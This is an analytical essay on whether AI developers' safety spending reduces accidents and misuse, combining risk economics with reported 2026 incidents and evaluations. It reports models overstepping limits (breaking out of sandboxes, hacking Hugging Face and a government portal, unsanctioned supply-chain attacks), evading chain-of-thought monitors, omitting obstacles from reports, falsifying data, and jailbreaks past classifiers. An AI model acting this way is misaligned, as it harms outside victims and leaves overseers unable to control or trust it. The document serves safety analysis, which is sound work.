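# Do an AI developer's safety investments change the probability of accidents or misuse?

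## What does it mean for a developer to change its own risk?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, invest in safety by using money, staff, computing power or delay to make harm from their models less likely or less severe. These investments include testing models before release, training them to refuse dangerous requests, securing the computers they run on, and using software to monitor what they do. Holding back a finished model also counts, because the developer gives up revenue while it waits.

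A developer that estimates the chance of harm from its own model also influences that chance, through its budget, hiring and release dates. Economists call such a risk endogenous, meaning that the probability depends on the actions of whoever faces it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he described the size of the risks from AI as "something we could change with our actions". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and frequent critic of the AI companies, responded to the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agreed that a careless developer can make matters much worse, and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems. But he objected that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Both accept that the risk is endogenous,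 but they differ on how far a developer can reduce it.

### Accidents, misuse and four meanings of "it works"

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, including harm from a model that acts against instructions. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately brings about with a model's help. The damage can look the same in both cases. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was assigned to find figures on Australian government spending on medicines for skin diseases. When it could not get them easily, it found a way into a non-public part of a government statistics portal, ran commands there and took files and login credentials, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *ההשקה בוטלה* ("The launch is cancelled"). OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to personal medical records. This was an accident because nobody had asked for a break-in. If a user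 had told the model to break in, the same commands would have been misuse.

One capability can therefore contribute to both kinds of harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to ynet, OpenAI said this calls for protection against people who ask the model to attack and against a model that attacks unasked. These two threats need different safeguards (measures around or inside a model that block, detect or limit harmful use or behaviour). For example, a filter that screens users' requests for signs of criminal intent would not have flagged a question about skin medicines.

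People who say that safety spending works may be making any of four claims:

- The incident rate falls. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, and exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as tasks run or users served.
- The developer that spends the money has fewer incidents.
- The world has fewer incidents, counting every developer.
- Incidents do less damage when they happen.

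A developer can lower its incident rate and still cause more incidents. In an example with invented numbers, a developer's AI agents cause 5 incidents per million tasks and run 10 million tasks a year, which makes 50 incidents. The developer invests in safety and the rate drops to 1 per million. Meanwhile the business grows, and the agents now run 100 million tasks a year, which makes 100 incidents. The rate has fallen by 80 per cent, but the number of incidents has doubled because exposure (the number of tasks) grew tenfold while the rate fell only fivefold. Any growth beyond fivefold would have raised the number of incidents.

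Whether the world is better off depends on where the extra 90 million tasks came from. If customers moved them from a rival whose agents also caused 5 incidents per million, that rival used to have 450 incidents on them. The world's total therefore falls from 500 to 100, even though the safer developer's own count rises from 50 to 100. If the tasks are new work, the world's total rises from 50 to 100. Even then, total damage would fall from $500,000 to $400,000 if the average cost of an incident fell from $10,000 to $4,000. But a single $1 million incident among the hundred would outweigh that saving, and for rare, very large harms neither the count nor the average is much of a guide.

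Even then, a comparison of last year with this year is not the effect of the spending. The effect is the gap between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the developer chosen otherwise. If the agents would have run 100 million tasks anyway, then without the investment they would have caused 500 incidents, and the investment prevented 400. If customers handed over the extra work only because the agents had become reliable, then without the investment exposure would have stayed at 10 million tasks, and the investment added 50 incidents. The same observed numbers fit both stories. (A developer might also take on riskier work because its models have become safer, which economists call risk compensation.)

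### Lowering the chance of a loss and lowering its size

The standard economic treatment of a risk that people can change is *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, which Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published in 1972. They define self-protection as spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as buying a better lock, and self-insurance as spending that lowers the size of the loss if it happens, such as paying to keep jewels in several houses. If a person spends *x* on self-protection and *y* on self-insurance, the expected loss is *p*(*x*) × *L*(*y*), where *p* is the probability of the loss and *L* is its size. The person wants to minimize *p*(*x*) × *L*(*y*) + *x* + *y*. Each kind of spending therefore reduces the return on the other. Once self-insurance has halved the loss, for example, every percentage point that self-protection takes off the probability is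 worth half as much. Ehrlich and Becker acknowledged that many real measures do both.

They also found that market insurance, which people buy from an insurer, is a substitute for self-insurance, because both reduce the loss a person bears. Insurance has a less predictable effect on self-protection. People with insurance may protect themselves more if the insurer lowers the premium when their probability of loss falls. If the premium doesn't depend on their precautions, they have less reason to take any.

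AI developers work to reduce both the probability of harm and the damage it does. Training a model not to attack other people's computers, or cutting a test cluster off from the internet, lowers the probability. A monitor that halts an agent after its first forbidden command limits the damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layered safeguards. If one layer fails, the others are meant to prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff.

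The word "self" fits these companies badly, though, because Ehrlich and Becker's householder bears the loss, while a developer's accidents can harm others. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for offensive cyber skills escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. A developer bears such harm only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation.

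### Diminishing returns

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), gave self-protection a definite shape. They studied a firm that spends money to protect a set of information, and one of their formulas for the probability of a security breach was

*p*(*x*) = *v* / (1 + *ax*)^*b*

Here *x* is the money spent on extra security, and *v* is vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. The larger the constants *a* (greater than 0) and *b* (at least 1), the more a given sum reduces the probability of a successful attack. That probability never reaches zero, however much the firm spends.

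If *v* = 0.4, *b* = 1, and *a* = 1, with spending measured in millions of dollars, the probability of a breach is 0.40 with no spending. It falls to 0.4/2 = 0.20 at $1 million and to 0.4/3, or about 0.13, at $2 million. The first million lowers the probability by 20 percentage points and the second by less than 7.

Because returns diminish, further spending eventually costs the firm more than it saves. Suppose a breach would cost $10 million and the expected loss without protection is $4 million. The first million of spending reduces the expected loss by $2 million, but the second reduces it by only about $0.67 million, so the firm should spend exactly $1 million. Gordon and Loeb proved that for this family of formulas, and for one other that they examined, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of its expected loss without protection, which is about $1.5 million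 in this example.

That calculation counts only the firm's own loss. If the same breach also does $80 million of damage to other people, the best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is $5 million, which lowers the probability of a breach to under 0.07. A developer that stops at $1 million has chosen correctly for itself but leaves the public with three times the risk it would face at $5 million.

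Gordon and Loeb assumed the formula's shape and did not fit it to data on breaches. In the formula, the first dollar spent reduces risk the most, but some safety measures do not work that way. A sandbox with one gap contains very little, so most of the benefit may come from closing the last gap. The formula also treats *v* as constant, but an AI developer's *v* tends to rise with each more capable model.

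### Why heavy spenders can look more dangerous

Suppose the formula above applies to two developers, with the same constants and the same $10 million loss. One has a modest model (*v* = 0.4) and the other has a more capable one (*v* = 0.9). Each spends the amount that is best for it.

| | Modest model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm with no spending | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Best spending | $1 million | $2 million |
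| Probability of harm at that spending | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of harm had it spent $1 million | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The second million that the heavier spender put into safety cut its risk from 0.45 to 0.30. Its risk is still 50% higher than that of the developer that spent half as much, because it spent more in response to a more dangerous model, and the spending only partly offset that danger. An outsider who sees only spending and harm might therefore conclude that safety money is useless or even harmful.

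Statisticians use different notation for the two quantities. *P*(harm | *x*) is the probability of harm among developers that spend *x* on safety. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation *P*(harm | do(*x*)) for the probability of harm if somebody set a developer's spending at *x* regardless of how dangerous its models were. The two probabilities can differ. In medicine, for example, patients on the strongest drugs often die sooner than other patients because doctors give those drugs to the sickest. A developer needs the second probability to know what its next million will buy, but a table of companies and their incidents gives the first.

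OpenAI's safety spending went up in the summer of 2026 because danger had gone up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had added urgency to its safety work: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's risk framework. A chart of OpenAI's safety effort against its incidents over those months would show both rising, so it would not show what effect the effort had. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left in 2026, complains that the company habitually fixes problems only once they emerge. If he is right, the link from danger to spending is especially strong at OpenAI.

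Anthropic's case is less clear. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei said no specific incident or concern lay behind the delay he announced in November 2026. But a developer can also respond to danger it expects, which distorts the comparison just as past incidents do, and Anthropic raised its standards with its next generation of models in mind.

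An opposite bias can make safety spending look more effective than it is. A company that spends freely on safety may also hire more careful engineers and listen to them more, which would lower its risk at any level of spending. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the answer could differ between developers.

### What developers are known to put in

Public figures on safety investment cover staff, computing power and time. These measure effort (*x* in the formula) but not *a* or *b*, so they cannot show how much risk the effort removed.

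**Staff.** In 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the main developers how many people they employ on safety, and they declined to answer. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column in Mint reported that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. The count was generous in including people with vague job titles, temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, though the columnist accepted that it probably missed others. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low, but none gave another figure. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true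 number.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, has said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which appears to be a copy of another outlet's coverage. Subtracting his number from Glass.ai's count leaves only about 54 people for Google DeepMind and xAI together, so he and Glass.ai probably defined safety work differently. A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work), and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Without a common definition, a ranking of developers by safety headcount would mostly reflect how jobs are labeled.

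A developer's announcement of a safety budget is weak evidence that it will make the effort, let alone reduce the risk. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. According to its sources, OpenAI turned down requests for computing power from the team leading the work, which held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

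In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add 2 per cent to the total. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to monitoring and to research on making models behave as people intend (alignment). He gave no percentage in the remark, which thezvi quoted.

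**Time.** OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while staff tested and strengthened its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the accompanying measures. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. That would nearly double its safety staff by Glass.ai's count, though by Anthropic's account the increase is smaller. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.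 It had paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News reported.

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect of a delay also depends on the pace of development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, but safety staff still get only six weeks to work.

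Outsiders cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough to go ahead. The post still accepts that there was a delay. Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore fairly credible, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its exact length.

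Anthropic's announcement contained one number that looks closer to a result, the more than 18,000 security issues that the company said it had found and fixed in its internal systems. But that total depends on how many flaws there were and how hard the company searched, and AI tools have made searching much easier across the industry. The total also does not measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. The chance of a break-in depends on the flaws that the search missed, and no one can count those.

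## Does safety work make accidents rarer, or move them somewhere else?

A developer can prevent an accident at four points: it can train the model not to attempt the harmful act, monitor it so that somebody can stop the act partway, contain it so that the act cannot reach anything valuable, or decide not to release it. OpenAI used all four on its Astra models in 2026. The UK government independently tested one of those models, and its results did not match OpenAI's.

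### Four routes to prevention

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason. A model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. If the score counts only finished tasks, the model learns to get past obstacles, including the ones it ought to respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions when they came up. OpenAI also trained the model to stop and ask the user before steps such as making a purchase. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against models that misbehave unprompted, and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

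In monitoring, a second AI model reads what the first one does and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. OpenAI monitors every internal use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, and an alarm pages staff who can stop the work. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes that the model writes before it acts. Deleting a database looks bad whatever the notes contain. The notes matter most for subtle misconduct, such as deliberately doing weak work on a safety test, because the actions alone look just like an honest failure.

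Chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating material than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra can do much more without writing any notes. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evasion in some tests. He expects that reading the chain of thought will soon be of little use where it matters most. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor limited to the model's actions would still catch many kinds of highly destructive behaviour.

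Containment does not depend on what the model is inclined to do. Staff run the model in a sandbox or cut its connection to the internet so that an attack can't reach outside systems. OpenAI says it used part of the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in to work on isolation and network controls. But on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access. The drawback is that a model can't look anything up online while it trains.

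The last route is to hold a finished model back. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Nearly two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The replacement was therefore worse than the model already on sale in one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short, though it may still have been better than GPT-6.1.

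The benefit of shelving a model is the harm it would have done minus the harm done by whatever people use instead. OpenAI's customers went on using GPT-6 Astra in October, so the decision to shelve prevented only the difference in harm between two closely related models. Shelving also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. The model that broke into the Australian statistics portal in June was experimental, so a decision not to release it to the public would not have stopped the break-in.

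### A large fall on OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's clearest evidence that training works comes from a test of office tasks. The company placed its models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI recorded how often a model caused something the user had not intended, such as a data leak or an unauthorized purchase.

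It ran the test twice, once with no special instructions for the model and once with a confirmation policy, which lists the actions the model must get the user's approval for before taking. OpenAI's customers get the version with the policy by default.

| Outcome | Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | No | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome | Yes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
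| Unauthorized transaction | No | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transaction | Yes | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | No | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | Yes | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The overall rate fell by 82 per cent from Sol to Astra without the policy, and by about 63 per cent with it. The second figure is the fairer estimate of what customers gained, because they use the models with the policy in place.

The table also gives a rare look at how two safety measures combine. The policy alone took Sol from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, so it left 43 per cent of the bad outcomes. The new model alone took the rate from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent, which left 18 per cent of them. If the two measures had worked independently, both together would have left 18 per cent of 43 per cent, for a rate of about 1.4 per cent. The actual rate was 3.0 per cent, twice as high. The measures overlap: much of what the policy prevents, the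 newer model no longer tries. A developer that adds up the separate effects of its safeguards will therefore overstate what they do together. (Astra differs from Sol in more than its safety training, so the comparison credits training with whatever else changed.)

A second study came closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models redo the final turn of each conversation with simulated tools. An automated monitor graded the results for severity. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as switching off a monitoring system or deleting stored data without approval, and Astra received 34. If the models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would be very unlikely.

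The main weakness of this comparison is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's. If, to use invented numbers, the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60 per cent of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a fall of 30 per cent rather than the 53 per cent OpenAI measured. The improvement would disappear entirely only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely for conduct as blatant as deleting data, but more plausible for quiet deception. In one category, searching for login credentials, Astra was flagged more often than Sol.

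Training can also get cheaper. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which AI agents doing safety research mitigated ten target failures. If such agents can do work that would otherwise require scarce staff, each dollar of safety spending removes more risk. But a target failure is by definition one that somebody has already noticed. The study therefore supports the claim that developers can repair known faults, but it is much weaker evidence about faults nobody has found yet.

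### The opposite result in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test inspired by recent accidents. AISI gave Astra a hard cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed, with an internet connection that appeared to have been left on by mistake. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach anything real. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

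Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the exercise. Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to do serious harm in this test, although it was far safer than Sol in OpenAI's office test.

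OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's post, lists a lower figure for Astra from AISI's tests, 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs). AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so the 29.2 per cent figure may come from later or different versions of the scenario. Both figures are well above Sol's 6.3 per cent, though only the higher one comes from a published comparison with Sol.

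In the 499 runs, the instructions did not specify whether using the internet was allowed. The card reports that when AISI reworded them to rule it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. The rewording cut the rate thirtyfold, a bigger change than the difference between the two models.

### Why the tests disagree

Every office task could be completed safely, whereas AISI's exercise was hard, previous attempts had failed, and the forbidden route looked open. A model that is careful when it can finish a task safely can still take a forbidden route when it is stuck.

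Skill matters too. AISI counted completed attacks, and the rate of completed attacks is

share of runs in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

Suppose Sol attempts an attack in 60 per cent of runs and succeeds in 10.5 per cent of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs. If Astra attempts one in only 40 per cent of runs but succeeds in 73 per cent of its attempts, it completes one in 29.2 per cent of runs. These shares are invented, but they match both of AISI's results, and under them Astra, the newer model, misbehaves less often but does more damage. The gap in skill is certainly wide. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that in a later AISI exercise, Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

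Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built its own test, using hacking exercises that were nearly or wholly impossible and planting a tempting target, a honeypot, in the surrounding test equipment. With the most reasoning time allowed, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of cases. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3 per cent of the time.

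So Astra left a forbidden target alone in one set of hard hacking exercises and attacked forbidden targets in another. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the honeypot test, though it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere in training. What Astra learned carried over to planted servers inside the test, but only partly to open-source projects on what looked like the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that a score of zero against two planted targets is limited evidence about anything else. A developer that fixes the problem behind its last accident and then tests for something similar will get better results than an outsider who varies the setting.

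Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and nobody knows how large that effect is. In the AISI runs, Astra's chain of thought often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had good reason to think the environment was simulated, AISI's figure overstates the danger. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models did real harm after wrongly concluding that parts of a real environment were simulated. The same uncertainty weakens the reassuring results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, against 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, its testers also saw signs that Astra had recognized an evaluation in about half of its runs. Apollo concluded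 that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### From a test rate to a rate in use

None of these percentages is an accident rate, because OpenAI and AISI both chose situations likely to cause trouble. In the office test, Astra produced a misaligned outcome in 3.0 per cent of tasks with the confirmation policy on. In the simulation built from employees' ordinary Codex tasks, serious flags appeared in 0.063 per cent. The definitions of misbehaviour differ, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of the nearly fiftyfold gap.

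Safeguards widen the gap between tests and public use. OpenAI ran its alignment tests without most of the outer protections that the public version has, and AISI turned the classifiers off. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its report on the company-network exercise, AISI warns that results obtained with the safeguards disabled do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. Such a test measures how the model behaves if every other layer of protection fails.

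The incident rate in use also depends on the mix of work. Neither tester would advise taking the two tests at face value, but if we do, moving from Sol to Astra prevents 5.0 incidents per hundred office tasks and adds 22.9 per hundred hard hacking exercises. Astra would then cause fewer incidents overall as long as hacking exercises made up less than about 18 per cent of the work, which is true for almost any customer. But if one completed supply-chain attack is as bad as a hundred office mishaps, Astra does more total harm once hacking exercises exceed about one task in 460.

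Astra was therefore probably the safer model for a developer's ordinary customers, but probably the more dangerous one for the small group of people, largely safety testers in 2026, who routinely give AI models difficult hacking exercises with the filters off.

### The accidents that happened during testing

METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring software worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

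Several layers of protection failed. Training had not taught the models to leave outside systems alone when they could not solve an exercise. The barriers between the agents and between the test and the internet both leaked. Monitoring also failed, or at least came too late. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were the likely source.

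Anthropic disclosed its own breaches at the end of July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Somebody had misconfigured a test environment supplied by an outside firm and left it connected to the open internet. One of the models, Mythos 5, planted software that ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported. The review found one affected organisation for every 47,000 runs, a low rate that still meant real victims. A developer can miss such events for months because no team reads 141,000 transcripts as they come in.

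AISI had an accident too. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and the investigation found agents that had acted against real people and organisations. Most of the incidents involved Mythos 5 and a few involved Sol, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. He found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined live internet access with disabled classifiers. OpenAI says AISI's instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not cover how they could use the open internet. AISI named that gap as a possible contributing cause.

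Irregular, a private firm that tests models' cyber skills, was the tester in two further cases, one with a Meta model and one with a Google model. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in August that Meta's model had hacked another company during testing. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* also described a private cybersecurity tester whose work with AI models led to the exploitation of real systems on the internet. When several developers rely on the same few testers, one weakness in a tester's equipment can cause accidents for all of them.

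### Did testing move the accidents?

These cases give some support to the claim that safety work relocates harm. A company that had never tested its models' hacking skills would not have had these accidents. The testers removed protections that ordinary users cannot remove so that they could measure danger, then gave the models the kind of problem that leads to such accidents. The accidents harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the tests.

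The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general theory of why safety measures can cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. An added safety device is one more part that can fail or affect the others in unforeseen ways. At the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit, for example, designers added metal plates as a late safety feature. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

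The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the 1960s the US Air Force kept an armed bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the Air Force lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a fault. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the ice near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have destroyed the station and looked very much like the Soviet attack that the flights were meant to rule out.

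Sagan later set out the redundancy problem in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites. Backup layers can add less safety than expected for three reasons: a single cause can defeat several at once, people relax because they assume somebody else is checking, and managers take more risk because they feel protected. To illustrate the first reason, suppose three independent layers each fail one time in ten. All three then fail together one time in a thousand. If a single decision switches off two of them, the risk rises a hundredfold to one in ten, even though the developer's design still shows three layers.

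AISI's July accident fits this description well. Its staff disabled the classifiers and opened internet access to measure the model's underlying skill in conditions close to those of a human attacker. With both safeguards removed, only the model's training protected the public during the test. Anthropic's case involved a developer and an outside supplier. Each can assume in such an arrangement that the other has checked the network, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

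AISI's simulation of Astra gives the clearest example of an unforeseen interaction, between a safety habit and an automated reply that were each harmless on their own. OpenAI trains Astra to ask before consequential steps, and in the simulation Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. No human was there to answer, and it got an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took that as approval to attack, even when it had written in its notes that the reply was probably automatic.

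Still, Perrow's theory explains less of the 2026 record than it first appears to. He distinguished system accidents, in which several small failures combine in ways nobody expected, from component failures, in which one part breaks and the consequences are predictable. A hacking exercise left connected to the internet is close to a component failure. It was easy to foresee and could have been prevented without adding complexity. The Hugging Face case, in which hundreds of agents cooperated through a channel nobody had planned, is a much better candidate for a system accident.

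The claim that safety work moves accidents elsewhere also looks weaker when compared with what would have happened without the tests. The same models would have had the same tendencies, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have known less about them. Some of those tendencies also appear outside hacking exercises, as in the Australian break-in. Customers also give models tasks that are too hard, and many connect them to the internet. The classifiers would have stopped some of the resulting attacks, but a developer that had never seen the behaviour would have had less reason to build classifiers or monitors against it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools and built the honeypot test. AISI based its supply-chain test on the summer's accidents.

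No one knows how much harm this prevented. AISI considers information from past incidents valuable for finding related failures, but calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem. Learning from past incidents moves some future accidents from public use to the laboratory, which is an improvement if the laboratory can contain them.

In 2026 the laboratories often could not, mostly because they had invested too little in the safety of the tests themselves. The missing measures were ordinary: a closed network, a clear rule about using the internet, and someone watching the traffic. AISI's rewording experiment suggests that the rule alone would have helped a great deal, but not enough. At 2 attacks in 500 runs, 141,000 such runs would still produce more than 500 attacks, which a physical or software barrier would have to stop. On 1 October AISI published an update on security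 changes to its tests and the work that remained.

AISI's simulated internet is the strongest evidence that tests need not cause accidents, because it exposed Astra's supply-chain attacks without putting any real system within the model's reach. Its drawback is that it is less realistic than a live network, and this is a growing problem because models are getting better at recognizing simulations. OpenAI found signs of such awareness in 9.6 per cent of Astra's simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent of Sol's, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of it than GPT-6 Astra. If simulated tests stop being informative, testers will feel pressure to go back to live networks, with models that are much better at breaking into them.

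## Do safeguards prevent misuse, or send misusers elsewhere?

People who want to cause harm can study a developer's defences and return after a failed attempt, unlike a model that breaks into a forbidden server because it is stuck on an exercise. They learn which requests a model refuses, reword them, open new accounts and compare products, so a safeguard can stop working even though nobody has changed it. They can also stop using the developer's model, and then the developer's own figures improve whether or not the world is any safer. Criminologists call it displacement when harm moves to another place, method, model or developer after one route has become harder.

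### The stages of an attempt

Suppose a man wants to steal a company's customer records with a model's help. He first has to choose a model, and its developer can check his identity, refuse service in his country or reserve its most capable models for approved customers. He then has to get useful answers from the model, but the developer will have trained it to refuse such requests and may also filter the conversation with classifiers.

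A misuser who gets answers from a model still has to act on them, and the defences he then meets are mostly run by organisations other than the developer. They include the target company's patched software and email filter, and the bank that freezes a suspicious transfer. For a biological weapon, the equivalent might be a DNA supplier that screens its orders. Someone may also catch him. The developer can search its records, ban his account and pass what it knows to the police or to other developers.

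Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. The number of bans measures enforcement rather than safety, because nobody knows how many such accounts Anthropic missed or how many of the banned users came back.

### What classifiers do to the success rate

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on filters that block answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer as it appeared. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of harmful and permissible content. In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 artificial attacks, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent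 succeeded with them. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on most of the harmful questions in a field. When Anthropic opened a later version to a public challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within days.

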